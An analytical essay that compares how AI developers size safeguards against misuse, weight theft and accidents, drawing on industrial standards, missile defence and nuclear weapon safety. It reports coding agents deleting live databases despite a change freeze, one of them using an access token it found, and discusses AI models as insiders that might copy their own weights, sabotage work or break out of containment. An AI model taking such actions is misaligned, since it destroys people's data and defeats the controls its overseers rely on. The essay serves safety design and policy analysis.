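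The 63% applies only to the first success. After that, a reusable method works almost every time. Finding it may have cost the attacker $1,000, but if he shares it with 999 other people, the cost is a dollar each. A designer who compares the cost of breaking in with one person's gain from one use will therefore build too small a safeguard. It is better to compare that cost with the total that everyone with the method could gain before the operator fixes the flaw. A quick fix reduces that total, so it can be worth as much as a stronger barrier.

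When people commit a crime for money, their expected gain is a useful guide to how much they will spend on it, because few fraudsters will knowingly spend $1,000 to steal $100. Expected gain is of little use for estimating the effort of someone who wants to kill large numbers of people and would give everything he has to do it. The designer has to base the safeguard on that attacker's money, skill and time, which are limited.

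### When attackers can go elsewhere

Attackers also compare safeguards and switch to models with weaker ones, which economists call substitution. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of skilled work to get dangerous help from one company's model and five hours to get the same help from a rival's. If the first company raises its figure to 2,000 hours, a well-informed attacker will still use the rival's model, so the total harm doesn't change.

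The benefit of a safeguard against accidents, by contrast, doesn't depend on what other companies do. If the first company halves its agent's error rate, its customers lose half as many files.

Strengthening a safeguard against attackers does little more to reduce harm in the world once a comparable model is easier to use, because attackers can switch to it. How much this limits the safeguard's value depends on the model's uplift, which is the harmful capability it gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. If no other tool can match the model's help, its safeguards can keep all of that uplift from attackers, so the developer of the most capable model has the strongest reason to spend heavily on them. That reason weakens when rivals catch up, particularly if one of them publishes its model's weights. People who have the weights can train the refusals away and run the model on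 their own machines, where nobody is watching.

Developers can also use substitution as an excuse not to strengthen their safeguards. If they all reason that attackers would go elsewhere, the easiest route stays easy. The possibility of substitution is a better argument for a common minimum standard than for doing nothing. Attackers also need to know their options to switch, and many probably don't. A careless user may give up instead of trying other models.

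### Two scales in one plant

Industrial plants size safeguards both by how often they may fail and by the opponents they must resist. A chemical works, for example, may have an emergency system that shuts down a process when the pressure rises too far. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, assigns such a system one of four integrity levels, each tied to a tolerable rate of failure. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the cybersecurity of industrial control systems, also has four levels, but each describes an opponent. The failure rates below are approximate and come from Lohn.

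| Level | IEC 61508: failures per occasion when the system has to act | IEC 61508: failures per hour in continuous use | IEC 62443: what the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Casual or coincidental violation |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
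| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | Sophisticated attack with extended resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

The same number means different things in the two standards, and a system may need a high level in one and a low level in the other. A shutdown system at integrity level 3 should fail about once in every thousand times the pressure rises dangerously. But an attacker who takes over its controller can switch off the shutdown and then raise the pressure, in which case the system is certain to fail, however reliable its valves are.

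IEC 62443 defines its levels by the kind of threat they address and attaches no probabilities to them. The lowest level covers people who overstep without much effort, as well as some mistakes, so it corresponds roughly to unauthorised use. The top level covers opponents such as a well-funded state team. This is a sensible way to describe threats, since a plant can't collect statistics on an opponent who hasn't attacked yet. But choosing a level doesn't show that the plant would stop the opponent described at that level.

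The integrity levels have a similar problem. IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices for higher levels. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that specialists still did not agree on how reliable a system built with those practices is, which they called astonishing.

### Missile defence

Missile defence is a hard case because the accident and the attack involve the same weapon. On 19 January 1988 Sam Nunn, chairman of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, suggested that the Pentagon consider a small system to stop a missile launched by accident. The much larger Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was meant to counter a massive Soviet attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Seeks Safeguard Against Accidental Launches* (1988), the smaller system was an "insurance policy" that would detect the missile with radars and destroy it with ground-based interceptors.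 Nunn expected it to need at most a modest amendment to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side a single defended site with 100 interceptors. By April, defence contractors had drawn up three plans, with options costing between $4 billion and $12 billion, and only one plan stayed within the treaty.

Part of the reason is that even one stray missile is hard to defend against. *In Too Deep*, an editorial in the same newspaper, pointed out that it could be heading for any of 2,000 or 3,000 targets. A partial defence can deter a deliberate attack because the attacker can't be sure which missiles will get through. It can't deter an accidental launch in this way, so a defence against accidents might have to protect more targets.

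It was also unclear how large an accidental launch could be. Fetter (1994) observes in *Strategic Defenses* that people usually imagined a single missile, but such accidents are so speculative that nobody could explain why one wouldn't involve more. For unauthorised launches, planners had a clearer rule, based on the chain of command rather than failure statistics. They counted all the missiles under one person's direct command. In Russia that meant a regiment of nine single-warhead missiles, or a submarine with twenty missiles and, at the time, 200 warheads.

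In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the Strategic Defense Initiative towards Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, or GPALS. *The President's New Focus for SDI* (SDIO, 1991), a Pentagon fact sheet, describes protection against "up to a few hundred warheads", whether launched deliberately, by accident or without authority. GPALS was to be less than half the size of the first phase of the original programme and cost $46 billion over 14 years. Fetter thought its designers had sized it for the 200 warheads on one submarine.

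Fetter assumed a goal of stopping 99% of warheads because each one could destroy a city. If a rogue submarine commander launched 100 warheads and the defence stopped 90, the other ten could kill millions of people. Fetter estimated that meeting the goal would require about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground, in two layers that failed independently and each stopped 90% of the warheads that reached it.

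A deliberate attacker can prepare for such a system, and the best-known way is to use decoys. Above the atmosphere, no air slows a light balloon, so it can fly alongside a heavy warhead and look much like one. Suppose the defenders have 500 ground-based interceptors, each with a 54% chance of hitting its target (a figure from one of Fetter's illustrations). Against 100 bare warheads, they can fire five at each, and on average about two warheads get through. If every warhead travels with nine perfect decoys, the defenders face 1,000 objects and have only enough interceptors to fire one at half of them. About 73 warheads then get through, although the interceptors work as well as before. Real decoys may be less convincing, but the attacker can add more of them.

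Fetter worried that even a limited defence would provoke countermeasures. A system that could stop 99 out of 100 warheads might stop about 320 out of 600 if it fired one interceptor at each warhead instead of the usual three and aimed its two layers at different warheads. The remaining 280 would still devastate the country, but a Russian planner would see that his side might lose more than half of a retaliatory strike, and he might respond by adding decoys to Russia's missiles. Any missile that Russia later launched by accident would then carry decoys too, so a defence meant for accidental launches could make them harder to stop.

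SDIO, by contrast, argued that GPALS would not fundamentally alter the Soviet ability to retaliate and so would give Moscow no reason to build more missiles. Fetter assumes in his estimates that each layer stops 90% of warheads. That may be too high, but a cautious planner on the other side would probably assume the same.

There was a cheaper way to deal with accidents. In 1991 the physicist Richard Garwin recommended helping the Soviet Union improve its own protections against accidental and unauthorised launch. Fetter likewise preferred better electronic locks, or devices that could destroy a missile after launch. These measures work because the owner of a stray missile also wants to stop it, so they are useless against a launch the owner intended.

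Later American plans were more explicit about the opponent. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, lists successive Clinton-era plans to defend against five missiles, then ten, then ten with limited countermeasures, and finally up to twenty with more advanced countermeasures. Whether the United States could stop even a small attack today is disputed. A 2022 study by the American Physical Society examined a hypothetical North Korean strike and found existing defences inadequate and planned ones unlikely to be adequate within 15 years. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagrees, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

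The Golden Dome programme has a far more ambitious design basis. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) describes its goal as defence against peer, near-peer and rogue adversaries, and therefore against large arsenals and advanced countermeasures. According to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*, President Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and promised that it would be working before the end of his term. That promise is hard to believe, given the doubts about defence against even a few North Korean missiles.

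### From missiles to models

AI developers can borrow from missile defense the habit of describing the opponent and their countermeasures. A claim that a classifier stops 99% of attacks is like a claim about interceptors tested only against warheads without countermeasures. To interpret the 99% figure, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attackers made, what they knew about the classifier and whether they could adapt to it.

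The submarine rule helps with unauthorised use. Operators can rarely predict how often an employee will misuse an agent, but they can look up the most damage any one account could do and reduce it if it is too high. For accidents, the lesson from Garwin and Fetter is to address the cause first. A developer can retrain an agent that tends to delete the wrong files, or the operator can remove its permission to delete them, and nobody will be trying to undo the change.

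Saturation carries over less well to AI safeguards. Interceptors run out, whereas an automated classifier can read every request if the operator pays for enough computing power. The people who follow up its alarms are scarcer, and an attacker could overwhelm them with false alarms.

Missile attackers also face constraints that many AI attackers don't. A country that launches a nuclear missile reveals where the missile came from, invites retaliation and may not get to try again. Someone with a few dollars and a false name can try to jailbreak a model thousands of times and then move to another one. But AI operators can see real attacks in their logs and may be able to strengthen a safeguard within days, while missile defenders have to rely largely on staged tests.

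The 99% standard shouldn't apply to every kind of misuse. Missile planners adopted it because a single warhead can destroy a city. A safeguard that makes online fraud ten times as expensive is worth having even if some fraudsters pay the extra cost. But if a model could give decisive help with a weapon capable of killing thousands of people, one successful misuse might be enough to cause those deaths. The developer would then need a standard close to the missile planners', against an opponent who can make many more attempts.

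## What AI developers and rules design their safeguards to withstand

Leading AI developers publish documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company intends to have ready by the time a model has them. These frameworks are the closest thing the industry has to a public design basis. Most of the figures in them describe how severe the harm would be or how capable the model is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for California and EU law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI does not state in either document what probability of such harm it would accept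 or how much effort a safeguard should withstand.

### Five classes of thief

The most precise descriptions of attackers concern the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, with rough upper limits on these resources for each class. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which a developer meets if it could probably stop an attacker of that class.

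| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

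Nevo and colleagues doubted that any developer could reach SL5 soon, or without help from governments. RAND's levels, like the IEC 62443 levels for industrial plants, describe an attacker but don't prove that a defence would stop one. A company can still use them to specify a test, for example by asking a red team to imitate ten experienced people with several months and $1 million.

### Thieves and customers

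RAND's scale doesn't apply to people who misuse a model through a chatbot or a programming interface. Thieves who succeed once have their own copy of the model, and the developer can't fix that copy or ban them from using it. Customers who misuse a model already have access to it, but they get answers one at a time from the developer's machines, so the developer can monitor them, cut off their access or fix the weakness they found.

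The skills involved in theft and misuse also differ. A company at SL4 might keep a state's hackers away from its weights while its model still answers a dangerous question that a patient stranger has reworded. To guard against theft, a designer needs to know the attacker's resources and initial access. For misuse, it is more useful to know how many people will try, how long a jailbreak takes to find, how much help it provides, and how soon the developer fixes it.

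*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, rates misuse through an interface as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse occurs, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This reasoning is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where the first successful use could already be large-scale.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had two AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards. The deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security standard required protection of model weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not require protection against state groups that target Anthropic specifically or a handful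 of other groups with similar resources.

Version 2.2 also removed the threat from sophisticated insiders from what the security standard covers. The change log in the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains why. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was concerned that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain, than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk.

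The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the point about numbers is weak. A single employee who put the weights online would permanently give everyone access to the unguarded model. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on such a leak being very unlikely, but Anthropic does not estimate its likelihood.

### The stated design bases compared

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19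 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new route. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" and assigns each a RAND security level.

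The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

| Document and threshold | Who it covers | Who it leaves out | How robust safeguards must be | Number or judgement |
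|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Persistent misusers; most thieves | States that target the company; sophisticated insiders | Withstand persistent misuse and most attempts at theft | Judgement, after red-teaming |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals and relatively small teams | Larger and state-backed teams, by implication | Jailbreaks hard to use reliably for long; weights safe from opportunistic theft | Judgement: a "strong argument" |
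| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Groups bound by a credible safety regime | Reliable jailbreaks unlikely; security around SL4 | Judgement, with a RAND level as a guide |
| OpenAI, High | Malicious users; misaligned models; thieves inside and outside the company | Nobody by name | Risk "sufficiently" minimised before release | Judgement |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same | Nobody by name | The same, but already during development; detailed standard not yet written in 2025 | Judgement |
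| Google DeepMind, weapons and cyberattack thresholds | Misusers; thieves up to SL2 | Crime syndicates, insiders and states as thieves, by implication | Remaining risk acceptable to the company | RAND level for theft, judgement for misuse |
| EU code | Non-state outsiders; insiders; others the developer expects | States, unless the developer expects them | "Sufficiently robust" under adversarial pressure | Judgement |

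The strictest entries are less binding than they look. For CB-1, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For CB-2, it recommends security around SL4 to the industry but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and applied to more kinds of use, and that it will do policy work on detecting and responding to such threats. What Anthropic's safeguards must withstand today therefore depends on that promise, not on the recommendation.

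Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for help with such weapons. Even this promise uses a past defence as the benchmark and does not describe an attacker the classifiers must withstand. If attackers get better tools, including better AI models, a classifier that is no more robust than before will stop fewer of them.

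OpenAI says its security requirements protect against internal and external adversaries, but it doesn't say how strong those adversaries are, so a reader can't tell whether they include a determined state agency. The company lists controls such as multi-factor authentication, access limited to what each job needs, and round-the-clock on-call staff, and it aligns them with general security standards.

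Developers also set different security levels for similar dangers. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that could help actors with low to medium resources work towards a chemical or biological weapon. On RAND's scale, SL2 security should stop a lone professional with $10,000. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, written for much the same danger, is meant to withstand attackers including organised crime groups, which RAND places at SL3. Google DeepMind reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

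### Insiders, human and artificial

Under the EU code, each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The third draft asked for at least RAND's SL3, but the final text lets the developer choose the level.

The code requires protections against outsiders, such as encrypted weights, restricted access and independent security reviews. Its protections against insiders include background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights. The code also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. OpenAI similarly lists staff screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity under "insider threats", along with running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, with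 outgoing connections blocked by default.

Anthropic's most demanding recommendation on insiders applies to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says that by the time such models exist, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that stage include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for signs of trouble from people or models.

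OpenAI wrote more specific requirements only after its agents had escaped. In August 2026 it was testing Astra, a model it thought might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at that level could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

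OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing already met its new security requirements, and that much of the rest would stay paused until it did. One requirement, similar to the single-failure criterion used in nuclear engineering, is that an attacker or a model should not be able to gain unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks by compromising one workload or supporting service.

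Under its monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. These figures include useful limits on how quickly people should react, but no limit on how many dangerous actions the monitors may miss.

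It is unclear whether the new rules amount to the Critical standard that the 2025 framework called for. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company does not appear to have published a new version. By November, OpenAI had defined the opponent more clearly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's containment is therefore designed to withstand roughly the best attacker the company can build.

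### Standards that depend on rivals

Developers' rules also allow for the possibility that people will substitute another company's model. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

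Anthropic goes further, because its commitments to delay a highly capable model depend on where its competitors stand. If it has a clear lead but lacks a strong safety argument for such a model, it will delay the model, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can make strong safety arguments, it will also wait until it can match them. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers will set the pace.

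The EU code has a narrower provision of this kind. A developer does not have to meet the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

Substitution justifies that exemption, but it doesn't justify relaxing safeguards against harm that the developer's own agents might cause by mistake or through misalignment. Anthropic's argument about pace can still apply there, but it concerns who leads the industry and is little help in deciding how strong a particular barrier should be.

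### The case for judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

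Anthropic later also gave up fixed lists of controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid". It now prefers to state the case a developer should be able to make and which attackers it should cover, so that safeguards can change as attack methods do. It also says it can't guarantee results against attackers who continually adapt.

In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, as a goal. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company said it was challenging to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

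A classifier's measured success rate may poorly predict how it will perform against next month's attacks, and a team with a numerical target may improve little besides its test score.

But the decision about when an argument is strong enough currently rests mostly with the company that wants to release the model. The forum post on OpenAI's framework calls the framework's misuse safeguards "fine directions" but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide.

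A wider review, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reached a similar conclusion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI published it in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds for safeguards were largely unquantified too.

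The scores depend on the criteria the reviewers chose and on what companies publish, so a firm with good internal targets could score poorly. The review also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's new controls. Neither change would have done much to supply the missing numbers, because Anthropic now relies more on argument and OpenAI's new figures are about response times.

Besides using judgement or probability, developers can specify the resources of the attackers their safeguards should withstand. RAND attached no exact probability to its levels but gave attackers a head count, an amount of time and a budget. For jailbreaks, developers could state, for example, that a team of a given skill with full knowledge of the safeguards should need at least 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

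OpenAI already has most of what it would need for this. Its suggested measures for safeguards include how well red-teamers succeed for the resources they spend, how long a known jailbreak takes to fix, and whether testers can open a certain number of accounts undetected. It also commits to identifying an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework contains no values. Since publishing the values might help attackers plan their budgets, OpenAI has a reason to round them, but hardly to omit them.

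### Where accidents appear

None of these documents sets a comparable design basis for accidents, partly because of their scope. Anthropic limits its policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with other concerns elsewhere. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, including that the harm be severe. A coding agent wiping a company's database would be far less severe than the harms either company's criteria cover.

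When the documents cover unintended causes, they mostly discuss misaligned models. Anthropic wants developers of the most advanced systems to show that their models "have not been deliberately or inadvertently trained with dangerous goals". Inadvertently training a model with such goals would be an accident, but the resulting model would need barriers that can withstand a capable adversary.

OpenAI comes closest to covering ordinary mistakes. One claim that could support releasing a High model is that it "consistently understands and follows user or system instructions, even when vague". OpenAI suggests supporting this claim with evidence from large-scale use, or realistic testing, in which the model consistently does what its users want. That would cover the agent that mistakes a live folder for a copy. Engineers estimate failure rates from this sort of evidence, but OpenAI does not say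 how consistent the model must be.

OpenAI's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents", a phrase also used in the EU code. But OpenAI's examples concern malicious actors and more damaging weapons, and its risk tiers measure how much a model helps a novice or an expert to create a threat. Neither the examples nor the tiers address how often a well-meaning laboratory worker might receive a dangerously wrong answer.

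The EU code covers accidents a little more fully. Its list of model tendencies that can contribute to large-scale risk includes "hallucination", or making things up, and unreliable performance. Signatories must report serious incidents regardless of intent, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. These reports could reveal how often accidents happen, but the code sets no maximum accident rate for developers.

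Leaving out everyday accidents is defensible because most are small, the business that runs an agent knows best what a mistake would cost it, and other rules cover products such as cars and medical devices. This defence gets weaker as agents gain control of larger systems. A mistaken command to a power grid or a payment network could conceivably cause $1 billion of damage without a malicious user or a misaligned model.

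A numerical standard would also be easier to set for accidents than for attacks, because developers can count serious errors per million ordinary actions. Testing could not confirm an error rate as low as aviation's, but it could estimate how often common errors occur, and customers could check that estimate against their own losses.

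## Design principles against accidents

Engineers can try to meet a target such as one lost database a year by making mistakes rarer or by designing the system so that a mistake does little damage. Older industries rely heavily on the second approach because people and machines keep making mistakes no matter how carefully they are trained or tested.

Some design principles keep a breakdown or a mistake from turning into a harmful action. A system with a safe default goes into a safe state when part of it stops working. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. Similarly, an agent with a safe default takes no action if its permission check crashes. An interlock blocks an action unless another condition holds. A microwave oven runs only with its door shut, so safety doesn't depend on the cook remembering to close it. Least privilege gives each person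 or program only the access its job requires. An agent whose login can only read the sales records can't delete them, however badly it misunderstands a request.

Other principles limit the damage once something has gone wrong. If a database refuses any command that changes more than 100 records, a wrong command damages at most 100 customer records instead of a million. The database also needs a limit on commands per hour, or an agent stuck in a loop will still damage all million records.

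Staged release limits the damage from faulty software. Suppose a company gives a new version of its agent to 1% of users, who run 10,000 sessions on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions will cause about ten failures, enough for staff to notice. A full release would have caused about 1,000. But a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has a 90% chance of not appearing that day, so staged release mainly catches common faults.

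If people can undo an action, the harm lasts only until somebody notices it. Confirmation, a deliberate second step, is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. Margins allow for errors in the designer's own estimates. For example, a 48-hour delay before deletion is too short to catch a mistake made at 6 p.m. on Friday that nobody sees until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Simplicity prevents failures that happen because nobody fully understands the system. Adding a second way to do the same thing, with slightly different rules, creates more opportunities for mistakes.

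### The Goldsboro crash

Nuclear weapons are an unusually hard case for these principles. A nuclear state wants a weapon that always goes off when ordered and never otherwise, and Wellerstein (2013) observes in *The final switch* that these two requirements can conflict.

Crews kept the nuclear material for early American bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash might set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. Sealed weapons were easier to maintain and could go on missiles, but they lacked the physical separation that had made the earlier ones safe. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes what replaced it. Donnell, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the complete weapon,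 writes that early safety rested partly on untested assumptions. One was that a short circuit would turn a damaged bomb into a dud, when some short circuits could make it more dangerous.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Both were set to "safe." Neither could arm until someone pulled out a pin sideways, a movement that was supposed to be unlikely in an accident. But the crew could pull the pin from the cockpit by a cord, and the pin came out as the aircraft twisted apart.

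The rest of the first bomb's arming sequence ran automatically. Its generator started as it left the aircraft, pressure switches responded to the falling altitude, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, an impact switch sent the signal to fire. Only the arm/safe switch prevented detonation, because it needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit and had not received one. Three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to a Sandia memo that Arms Control Wonk (2013) summarises.

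The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. But the impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" and damaged the contacts inside, according to a 1961 Sandia analysis in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The same type of switch had kept the first bomb from detonating after its arming sequence ran to the end.

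People can disagree about whether this counts as a success. In a Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, a speaker says that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. The film also mentions some 30 incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated unintentionally. We can't calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but it is still a poor record for the last barrier before a nuclear explosion.

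The pressure switches, timer and parachute had a different weakness. In effect they checked whether the bomb had fallen from an aircraft, and in the accident it had fallen from one. One lesson Donnell lists from the period is that an accident can mimic the conditions of normal use.

### The 1968 criteria and the three principles

Two more B-52 crashes scattered radioactive material in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in January 1968. That March Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent numerical safety limits to the Atomic Energy Commission. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, sets them out. They apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, and they count any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a detonation:

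- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

The limit for abnormal conditions is a thousand times higher, but it applies only to weapons that are already in an accident. The United States counted 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, about one a year. If each accident involved one weapon with a one-in-a-million chance of detonating, the chance of a detonation would be about one in a million a year. In normal conditions, 10,000 weapons that each last ten years would also have a combined chance of one in a million a year. That fits the National Security Archive's description of the 1968 standard as an annual limit of one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons.

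Nobody could confirm such figures by testing. By the rule of three, a tester would have to put three million weapons through accidents without a detonation, and the accidents would have to include ones nobody had thought of. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Sandia's engineers therefore looked for principles that would work without a complete list of accidents, and settled on three.

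Isolation keeps electrical and mechanical energy away from the parts that could set off the weapon. Those parts sit behind a barrier, and the switches that let energy through it stay locked until the right signal arrives.

Incompatibility means choosing a signal that an accident won't produce. The last switch at Goldsboro needed only 28 volts, a standard supply voltage on aircraft, which crossed wires might have provided. Later weapons require a distinctive pattern. A pattern of 24 pulses, each long or short, for example, has about 16.8 million possible versions, and stray electricity is very unlikely to produce the right one. The pattern doesn't have to be secret, because separate locks guard against unauthorised use.

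Inoperability is needed because any isolating barrier will fail in a hot enough fire. Designers include a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently before the barrier does. If the weak link fails at 200°C and the barrier holds until 600°C, a fire will disable the weapon before stray electricity can reach the firing circuits, with a margin of 400 degrees. Because the weak link depends on a physical property such as a melting point, it needs no sensor or power supply.

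Sandia also wants as few safety-critical parts as possible. Wolfgang adds that two subsystems in series, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand, have a combined failure rate of one in a million if they fail independently.

Unlike a bomb, an AI agent has to work all day, so its operators will tolerate much less inconvenience. The principles still have counterparts in software. A separate test database provides isolation. Requiring someone to type a database's full name before deleting it is a form of incompatibility, because a routine command won't contain that confirmation. An access token that expires after an hour works somewhat like a weak link, since it is useless by the time an agent finds it in an old file.

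### Three accidents with AI agents

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). A freeze on changes was in force, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The freeze seems to have been an instruction rather than an interlock, since the agent was still able to delete the database.

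Development was also not isolated from production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

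Masad confirmed the deletion and the missing separation in his post. Most other details come from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's answers to his questions. The agent's answer that it had panicked is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. NDTV reported that Masad promised a post-mortem.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to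 delete the storage that held the live database.

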